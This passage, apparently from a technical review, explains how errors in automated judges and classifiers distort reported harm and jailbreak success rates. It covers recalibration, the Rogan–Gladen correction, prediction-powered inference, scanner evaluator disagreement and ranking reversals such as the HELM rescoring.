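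They tested the theory on hate speech detection, with six pre-trained models, 14 datasets and 11 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99. ECE was a very poor predictor of how much recalibration would improve decisions. Their estimate, which averages the formula above over the scores, explained 88% of the variation in the gain from isotonic regression. Isotonic regression also improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods tested, including Platt scaling, and was at least ten times faster. This is consistent with the warnings about overfitting, which concern scores with few distinct values.

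Fine-tuning the models' last layer improved decisions more than any recalibration did, and so did *stacking*, which trains a second model on the text features and the first model's score. Recalibration treats all texts with the same score alike, even if some are much more likely to be harmful than others. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error *grouping loss*. If the three false alarms at 0.95 were all news reports quoting a threat, recalibration would still give all ten responses 0.70, while a model that could recognise news reports might separate those three from the other seven. Grouping loss worsens decisions most when the recalibrated score is close to the cut-off, because the true probabilities are then more likely to fall on both sides of it.

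The extra training can take a lot of computing time. The slower form of stacking took about ten million times as much as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried recalibrating different regions of the data separately, which took less computing than fine-tuning but gained less.

### How prevalence changes the choice

The cheapest detector also depends on how common harm is. Hu calculated each model's average cost per item as

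$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The model with the lowest cost was:

| Cost of a miss | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 times | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
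| 10 times | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma |

OLMo flags little, which helps it win in five cases where harm is rare, but flagging nothing would give a lower loss in all five. At 5% prevalence, with missed harms and false alarms weighted equally, OLMo's loss is 0.120 per item, compared with 0.05 for a detector that flags nothing.

Hu's comparison uses each model's ordinary verdicts, but a moderator could also raise the cut-off when harm is rare. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a set where half the items are harmful, real traffic is 5% harmful, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off on real traffic is then 1 to 10 odds of harm, or a probability of about 0.09. The lower prevalence divides the odds at every score by 19, so the matching cut-off on the balanced set is odds of 1.9 to 1, or a score of 0.66. Applying the 0.09 cut-off directly to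 the balanced-set scores would flag far too much.

A change in prevalence adds the same amount to every logit, so a temperature can't correct it, but the shift $b$ in Platt scaling can. Godau and colleagues fitted a temperature and a shift on the old labelled data from their 30 medical image tasks, weighting each class by how common they expected it to be in the new data. Calibration error stayed close to zero even when one class was ten times as common as another, whereas ordinary temperature scaling failed. The method needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labels. It also assumes that harmful and harmless items each keep the same distribution of scores, which is doubtful for toxicity.

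### Sending uncertain items to people

Another use of scores is to decide which items people should review. In Hu's simulation of this, the error rates on the items that people didn't review were:

| Model | No review | A fifth reviewed | Half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
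| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Sending a random half of the items to reviewers would, on average, leave the error rate on the other half unchanged, so every model's confidence was of some use. Qwen2.5-7B made more mistakes than Gemma overall but matched it once people reviewed half the items, because Qwen's confidence was better at picking out the mistakes. For all six models, token probabilities were a better guide than agreement between five sampled answers.

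Temperature scaling can't change any of these figures. It pulls all the scores towards 0.5 but keeps them in the same order of confidence, so the same items go to reviewers.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can change how verdicts rank by confidence, because they can move high and low scores by different amounts. With the original scores of the twenty responses, the detector is 95% confident in its "unsafe" verdicts and 90% confident in its "safe" ones. If people review the less confident half, they get the ten low-scoring responses, and 30% of the remaining verdicts are wrong. If recalibration lowers the 0.95 scores to 0.70, people review the ten high-scoring responses instead, and only 10% of the remaining verdicts are wrong. Temperature scaling with the best temperature, 2, would still have people review the low-scoring responses first, because confidence would be 81% for the "unsafe"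 verdicts and 75% for the "safe" ones.

### Averaging scores into a rate

Recalibration can also correct a reported rate, as long as researchers average the scores instead of counting verdicts. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested both approaches with model judges that rated AI-written answers to workplace tasks. People with experience in each occupation had rated the same answers from 1 to 9, and 61.1% got at least a 7, the lowest rating that meant an answer was usable without edits.

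Lyu and Thompson recalibrated the judges' scores to predict the average human rating, then counted how many predictions reached 7. The resulting share was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge. Predicted averages cluster in the middle of the scale, so the share above a cut-off can be wrong even when the overall mean is right. When they instead recalibrated the scores to predict the probability that a person would choose 7 or higher, the average probability was within 0.1 percentage points of the true share for every judge.

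However, a constant did about as well. Giving every unlabelled answer the same score, equal to the share of acceptable answers in the labelled data, also produces an average close to the truth, without any judge. Similarly, the recalibrated scores of the twenty responses average 40% because people had already labelled 40% of them as harmful.

The detector becomes useful when its recalibrated scores are applied to new, unlabelled responses. Suppose a second model also gives twenty responses, and the detector scores four of them 0.95 and sixteen 0.10. The correction from the first model changes 0.95 to 0.70 and leaves 0.10 unchanged, so the average is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 22%. A constant score would still give 40%. Counting verdicts gives 20%, which is slightly too low if the correction holds. For the first model, the same method was ten points too high.

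This relies on the stable calibration curve that Wu and Resnick favour. If only 30% of the second model's high-scoring responses are harmful instead of 70%, its true harm rate is 14%, but its recalibrated scores still average 22%.

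## How far do judge errors move a reported vulnerability rate?

Most published attack success rates are calculated by counting a judge's verdicts, so recalibrating the judge's scores often leaves the rate unchanged. Error correction adjusts the rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers measure on a human-labelled sample.

Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful responses, $\text{Se}$ the judge's sensitivity and $\text{Sp}$ its specificity. The rate that the judge reports is, on average,

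$$\rho = \pi\,\text{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})$$

The first term is the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms.

Gao doesn't give the attack success rates that the four judges in that study would have reported, but they follow from the published precision and recall. Of the 596 responses, 270 (45.3%) were harmful:

| Judge | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Reported rate |
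|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3.0% |

A paper could therefore have reported anything from 3% to 53% for the same responses, depending on its judge.

Misses and false alarms push the rate in opposite directions, and they cancel when the true rate is

$$\pi^* = \frac{1-\text{Sp}}{(1-\text{Sp}) + (1-\text{Se})}$$

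A judge overstates harm when the true rate is below $\pi^*$ and understates it when the true rate is above $\pi^*$. For the HarmBench classifier, $\pi^*$ is 86%, so the classifier overstates harm for almost any model. For Phi-3.5-mini, $\pi^*$ is 26%. Phi-3.5-mini understated harm on Gao's set, but with the same error rates it would report about 18% for a model whose true rate is 10%.

Under the formula, even a model that never produces anything harmful gets a reported rate of $1-\text{Sp}$, which is the minimum. For the HarmBench classifier, this is 16% if its false positive rate stays the same.

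### Working backwards to the true rate

Solving the equation for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\rho - (1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to a model's failure rate. The numerator removes the false alarms that a harmless model would cause, and the denominator scales up what is left. If the HarmBench classifier reports a 20.0% failure rate for a model, the corrected rate is (0.200 − 0.160)/(0.974 − 0.160), or about 5%.

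The denominator is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. The correction multiplies any error in the reported rate by $1/J$. If the reported rate is one percentage point too high, the corrected rate is 1.2 points too high for the HarmBench classifier, 1.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 19 for Qwen2.5-3B. So the formula can in principle correct any judge that does better than chance, but it is of little use for the weakest ones.

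The formula returns 45.3% for all four judges when applied to Gao's 596 responses. That isn't evidence that it works, because the error rates come from the labels on those same responses. The correction is only useful for responses that nobody has labelled.

### Why multiplying by precision fails

Gao recommends a simpler correction for the HarmBench classifier, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. On Gao's data, this gives 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.1%, close to the true rate of 45.3%.

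Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision gives the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful. This removes false alarms but leaves out harm the judge missed. The omission hardly matters for the HarmBench classifier, which missed only 7 harmful responses. For Qwen2.5-7B the same calculation gives 7.9%, and Gao says the correction doesn't fix low recall.

A bigger problem is that precision depends on prevalence, so a precision measured on one model's responses is wrong for a safer model. With the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity and specificity held fixed, the results are:

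| True rate | Reported rate | Reported rate × 0.835 | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 14.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 32.2% | 26.9% | 20% |
| 45.3% | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| 80% | 81.1% | 67.7% | 80% |

At a true rate of 5%, the shortcut still gives an estimate more than three times too high. The classifier's precision on the new model would be about 24%, and multiplying the raw rate by 0.24 would give nearly the right answer, but measuring that precision requires labelling flagged responses from that model. At a true rate of 80%, the shortcut's estimate is less accurate than the raw rate.

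### Many attempts at each request

False alarms do much more damage when an attack gets many attempts and a single success counts. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $K$ harmless responses is $1-(1-f)^K$:

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
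| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 16% | 16% | 82.5% | over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts per request, a judge with 99% specificity would count a model as broken on 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The HarmBench classifier's specificity is far lower, at 84%.

Misses matter less when each request is attempted several times, because the judge only has to catch one success per request. A judge with Phi-3.5-mini's sensitivity of 65% would miss three harmful responses in a row only about 4% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore push the reported rate upwards, even if the judge misses harmful responses more often than it wrongly flags harmless ones.

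Correcting a per-request success rate requires per-request error rates. In the example with 100 attempts, the judge's specificity for whole requests is 37%, so its false positive rate is 0.634. If the judge marks 70% of requests as broken and never misses a real success, the corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.634)/(1 − 0.634), or 18%.

Independent errors are the worst case in this calculation. A judge may instead make the same mistake on every answer to a particular request, for example because the request itself sounds dangerous. If it always flags the harmless answers to 1% of requests and never flags harmless answers to the rest, the false alarm rate stays at 1% however many attempts there are. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. The simplest remedy is to have people read the flagged responses. They can stop at the first real success for each request, so this takes far less work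 than labelling every response.

### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

A corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that takes this into account. It is based on the variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\rho(1-\rho)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

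where $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people have labelled. The published interval also adds small adjustments for small samples and cuts off values below 0 or above 1.

Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so $n$ can be very large, but increasing $n$ shrinks only the first term. Suppose the HarmBench classifier flags 20% of 1,000 responses from a new model, and we estimate the classifier's error rates from Gao's 596 labels. The corrected rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 0% to about 10%. Scoring 10,000 responses instead would lower the upper end only to about 9%.

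Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every true rate they tried. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Their example of a labelling budget is optimistic. They say that for the same judge and a reported rate of 30%, about 200 labels, split equally between the two types, give an interval shorter than 0.1. Their formula gives 0.13 for 100 labels of each type and just under 0.1 for 200 of each, so 200 may be the number per type. The example is also unusually easy. This judge would report 30% for a model with a true rate of zero, so the interval is cut off at zero and loses its lower half. If the judge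 reported 50%, the corrected rate would be 33%, and 200 labels in total would give an interval 0.21 long. Getting below 0.1 would take about 900 labels.

The labels don't have to be split equally. To keep the interval short, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}$$

A researcher first labels a small pilot sample, such as ten harmful and ten harmless responses, to estimate rough error rates, then uses the formula to divide the remaining labels between the two types. For the HarmBench classifier and a reported rate of 20%, the formula gives a ratio of ten harmless responses to one harmful response. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which can only be measured on harmless responses. With 200 labels, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about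 8 for an equal split.

That formula is an approximation for nearly perfect judges. In this example, minimising the variance directly would give a ratio of more than 40 to 1. The method is also difficult to apply in practice because nobody knows which responses are harmless until someone has labelled them. It is easiest to use with an existing pool of labelled responses that the judge hasn't scored yet.

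### When the judge isn't worth using

If people are labelling responses anyway, they could label a random sample from the new model and report the harmful share without using a judge. In the earlier example, 596 such labels would estimate a 5% rate to within about 1.8 points, compared with about 5 points for the corrected judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge has the advantage, assuming unlimited free verdicts and labels drawn at random from the same data. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies these minimum values:

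| True rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed to beat human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction thus becomes harder to justify as models get safer. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of answer quality. Both benchmarks measure which answer people prefer, and harm may be easier or harder to judge.

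The same trade-off appears in certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's reported rate, then lower that second limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They aim to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model below a chosen level, such as 5%.

With Gao's error rates for the HarmBench classifier, a model with a true rate of 5%, the limit, would have a reported rate of 20.0%. With 10,000 judged responses, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the passing threshold to about 16.8%. A harmless model would average 16.0%, so a model needs a true rate of about 1% to have even odds of passing. If people labelled 596 of its responses directly, it would have even odds at a true rate of about 3.5%. Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful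 than direct labelling only when the judge is good enough, and this judge isn't good enough for a limit as strict as 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines human labels and judge verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses under study, and the judge scores those responses too. The average difference between verdicts and labels in the sample is then subtracted from the judge's rate on the rest:

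$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = \rho - (\text{judge's rate in the sample} - \text{human rate in the sample})$$

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge only for a partial adjustment:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\rho - \text{judge's rate in the sample})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the judge's outputs out of the estimate. Researchers choose the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance.

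Suppose a judge flags 21% of 10,000 responses. People label another 200 at random and find 10 harmful ones. The judge flags those 10 and 30 harmless ones, or 20% of the sample. The methods then give:

| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.0% | 1.5 points |
| PPI | 6.0% | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 5.2% | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.2% | 3.0 points |

PPI adds the whole one-point difference between 21% and 20% to the human rate. PPI++ adds about a quarter of it, because only a quarter of the flagged responses in the sample were harmful.

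PPI and Rogan–Gladen both do worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the human labels alone, and adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts helps about as much as adding 50 human labels. If half the responses were harmful and the judge's error rates were the same, the verdicts would help about as much as 500 extra labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. It also proves that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from the same data.

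They then tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, the widest of which covers nearly every possible answer. Even the PPI++ intervals were slightly wider than the interval of about 0.25 that the 41 to 49 labels in each sample would give by themselves. The judges were too weak to add much, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46.

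### When the new responses differ from the labelled ones

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of the data under study, and leave other cases to future work. Many evaluations break this assumption by taking a judge's error rates from an older benchmark. Each method then depends on something staying the same between the old and new data.

The table applies the methods to a model with a true rate of 5%, using Gao's sample, where the rate was 45.3%. It assumes that the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed:

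| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | The true rate | 45.3% |
| PPI | The average gap between verdicts and labels | 12.5% |
| PPI++ with many verdicts | The harmful share of flagged and of passed responses | 18.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5.0% |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its wider intervals. The last two rows correspond to the stable calibration curve and the stable class-conditional densities that Wu and Resnick compared for toxicity scores.

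The table favours Rogan–Gladen because it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both datasets, as that method requires. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluators usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both, but they acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break it. Using the same judge and prompt isn't enough because error rates also depend on the text being judged.

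In jailbreak tests, a judge's false positive rate can depend on how often the tested model refuses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 40% of other harmless responses, such as vague or useless answers. If 38% of the harmless responses in the labelled sample are not refusals, the judge's false positive rate on that sample is about 16%. A safer model refuses much more often, so perhaps only 5% of its harmless responses are not refusals. The judge's false positive rate on that model would then be about 3%.

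If the model's true rate is 5%, the judge's labels give a rate of 7.7%. Correcting that with the old false positive rate of 16% gives −10%, which the researcher would report as zero. The uncorrected rate is closer to the truth, and the correction makes a model that sometimes gives harmful answers look perfectly safe.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, and then combining the corrected rates. Grouping responses by whether the model refused would solve the problem in this example. It would not help if the judge's error rates also changed within a group, for example because a new attack makes the model answer in stories.

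Evidence from outside harm detection shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the subject and on which model's answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a Gemma 4 model judge whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly. The judge's Youden's J was similar for the two models in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but very different in biology (0.18 and 0.53). Using the second model's biology result to correct the first model's score would therefore give a badly wrong correction. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any corrected estimate, and treating all estimates with caution when J is low.

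The safest approach is to label a random sample of the new model's own responses and use PPI++. This needs no assumption about older data, and with a reasonably large sample, the estimate should be no worse than one from the human labels alone.

### Changing the judge in a security scanner

Security teams often get attack success rates from automated scanners, which send a model many prepared attacks and score the replies. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores from Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, depend on its evaluators. Most of these evaluators are simple rules, such as searches for particular phrases.

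Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 replies. They had Grok 4.1 judge the same replies with a general rubric. Grok disagreed with Garak's own evaluators on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for the Continuation attack to 97% for Misleading.

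Two evaluators can disagree about many individual replies and still report the same vulnerability rate. If each flags ten replies out of a hundred, with no overlap, they disagree on 20% of the replies but both report a rate of 10%. The percentage of replies they disagree on is only an upper limit on how much their reported rates can differ.

Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a verifier in the 22 categories to find out which evaluator was right. Garak's evaluators agreed with it on 72% of replies, and Grok agreed on 89%. On the Misleading attack, Garak's evaluator agreed only 2% of the time.

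The verifier, itself a model, matched 93% of 200 labels made by one of the researchers, with ten false alarms and four misses. If it is wrong equally often on the rest of the data, Grok's agreement with people could be between 82% and 96% and Garak's between 65% and 79%, so Grok's would still be higher.

Erez and colleagues also say that reported rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. This margin is the share of verdicts on which Grok and the verifier disagreed, applied in both directions. It is a worst case, in which every disagreement shifts the rate the same way. Separate counts of false alarms and misses would allow a narrower estimate.

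Replacing a bad evaluator can be cheaper than correcting for it. Switching to Grok in the few categories with the most to gain raised overall agreement with the verifier from 72% to 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Switching in every category added $5.25 and raised agreement to 89.3%. The best mixture of old and new evaluators did slightly better, because Garak's rules outperformed Grok in four categories.

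### What developers publish about their graders

To correct a developer's published rate, a reader needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Developers' 2026 system cards (the safety reports released with new models) discuss grading errors, but the passages on jailbreaks and classifiers in the examples below don't give these two figures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak section gives no error rate for the grader and no indication that the intervals account for grading errors. According to the card, graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

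For jailbreaks that span several messages, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all $n$ attempts, so a single false alarm is enough to fail a safe model. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe attempts and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would pass all 100 of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 0.868 in the hate category, where higher is better. OpenAI attributes this score in a footnote to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests don't violate its policies, so the grader had counted acceptable answers as failures. The footnote doesn't give the number of false failures, so readers can't calculate a corrected score.

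Anthropic writes in a system card covering Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic gives no rate in that passage, and the comparison covers the classifiers that block requests in the live product, which may behave differently from the graders in an evaluation.

A very low reported attack success rate limits how high the grader's false positive rate can be, but not how many successful attacks it missed. On indirect prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Even if the remaining 0.21% were all false alarms, the grader's false positive rate on these tests would be only about 0.21%. If they were all real successes but the grader caught only half of the successful attacks, the true failure rate would be about 0.42%,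 and if it caught a tenth, about 2.1%. For a model this resistant, the grader's sensitivity (the share of successful attacks it catches) is a more important figure to publish than its false positive rate, and measuring it requires a set of attacks that people have confirmed as successful.

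## Can judge errors change which model or attack ranks first?

Many safety claims are comparisons, such as that one model resists jailbreaks better than another. A judge can get every model's failure rate wrong and still rank the models correctly, as long as it makes the same errors on all of them.

### When the order survives

The formula for the reported rate $\rho$ can be rewritten with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

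$$\rho = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\pi$$

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B, the first term is the same for both and drops out of the difference:

$$\rho_B - \rho_A = J\,(\pi_B - \pi_A)$$

For any imperfect judge that does better than chance, $J$ is between 0 and 1. The reported gap is therefore smaller than the true gap but has the same direction. This holds for every pair of models, so the ranking doesn't change.

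Judge errors can make the relative gap between two models look misleadingly small even when the ranking stays the same. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates from Gao's test, a model with a true rate of 5% looks only 1.2 times as vulnerable as one with a true rate of 1% (20.0% against 16.8%), when it is actually five times as vulnerable.

A weak judge can shrink the gap between models so much that sampling noise hides it. Qwen2.5-3B had a $J$ of only 0.05 in the same test, so models with true rates of 10% and 20% would get reported rates of about 1.1% and 1.7%. With 500 responses from each model, the safer model would get the higher reported rate about a quarter of the time, but almost never with accurate human labels.

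### When the order reverses

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from both models but raises more false alarms on model A:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Harmful and flagged, share of all responses | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Harmless but flagged, share of all responses | 13.5% | 2.4% |
| Reported rate | 22.5% | 20.4% |

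Model A looks more vulnerable than model B, although its true rate is half as high. The judge correctly flags 9 points more harm on model B, but its false alarms are 11.1 points higher on model A.

The reported rate is 12.5 points too high for model A and 0.4 points too high for model B. A reported order is wrong only if the error in the higher rate exceeds the error in the lower one by more than the reported gap. In the example, the errors differ by 12.1 points and the reported gap is 2.1. With a reported gap of 30 points, the errors would have to differ by more than 30 points to make the order wrong.

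Very safe models are easier to misrank because the gaps between their harm rates are small. Suppose two models have true harm rates of 1% and 2%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both. A specificity of 0.96 on the safer model and 0.97 on the other would reverse their order.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still rank them incorrectly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems are truly 50% vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. $J$ is 0.6 for both, so an equal $J$ doesn't prevent incorrect rankings either.

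Real judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, which jailbreak papers rarely do.

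*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked its judge, WildGuard, against two people's labels of 1,200 responses from 15 models. WildGuard was 88% accurate overall, slightly below the 90% the researchers had predicted, and at least 75% accurate on every model. On two sets of adversarial prompts, it caught at least 90.7% of the harmful responses from each of the twelve main models, but only about 60% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Missed harmful responses could therefore distort the ranking of those models only slightly, while false alarms could distort it much more.

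*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) publishes its evaluator's false positive and false negative rates for each subject area. Without seeing either verdict, reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed. They confirmed 58 false negatives and 8 false positives. Because they rechecked only disagreements, the review could raise the evaluator's measured accuracy but not lower it. Error rates by subject area also don't show whether the evaluator makes more errors on some models than on others.

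### Rescoring HELM in 2023

A judge's errors can differ between models because it scored them at different times. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested how much Jigsaw's unannounced updates to Perspective API affected published results.

Rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose scores dated from 2020, roughly halved the number of prompts labelled toxic. (The paper reports a fall of 49%, but its counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%.) Many of the old scores were obvious false alarms. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Few prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and some of those contained crude insults that the older version of the scorer had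 missed.

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used the current version of Perspective to rescore all the saved text from the 37 language models then in the HELM benchmark. Each model had continued the same 1,000 prompts five times. HELM had kept the toxicity scores from when each model joined, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective.

On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs classified as toxic, 13 models' values and 24 models' ranks changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. Its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but twelve other models were within that range. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places while its share stayed at 10.1%, because other models moved past it. A second measure averages, across prompts, the highest toxicity score among a model's continuations of each prompt. On that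 measure, 18 values and 21 ranks changed.

The order changed because the measuring instrument had changed. The models and their text were the same as before.

The least toxic models in HELM largely kept their places after the rescoring, so anyone using it to choose one of them would have had nearly the same shortlist as before. Cohere's models stayed in the top ten on all the measures. On the main measure, one moved from 8th to 6th and another from 5th to 7th after their scores changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

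Updates to Perspective also affected comparisons between methods for making models less toxic. The paper that introduced one such method, UDDIA, copied its baseline results from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs a few months after publication, its average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring every method with the same version of Perspective made UDDIA look worse relative to the others than in the published comparison, and made another method, DAPT, look better.

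Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison with the same version of the tool. They also suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to detect unannounced changes. Using one version removes errors caused by updates, but that version can still make different errors on different models' text. They had no human labels for the HELM outputs, so the new ranking, though more consistent, may not be correct.

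### Changing the judge on purpose

Newer studies have rescored the same responses with different judges or judge prompts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 prompts. All the prompts used the same definition of harm. Half asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and half for an overall one, and half told the judge that it was an expert. The harmful-response rates under three of the prompts were:

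| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert, second wording | 13.3% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Overall, expert, first wording | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall, no expert role, third wording | 37.5% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek was the most vulnerable model under all 12 prompts, although its rate varied by 24.2 points. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places. Zhang compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed on fewer than one pair on average.

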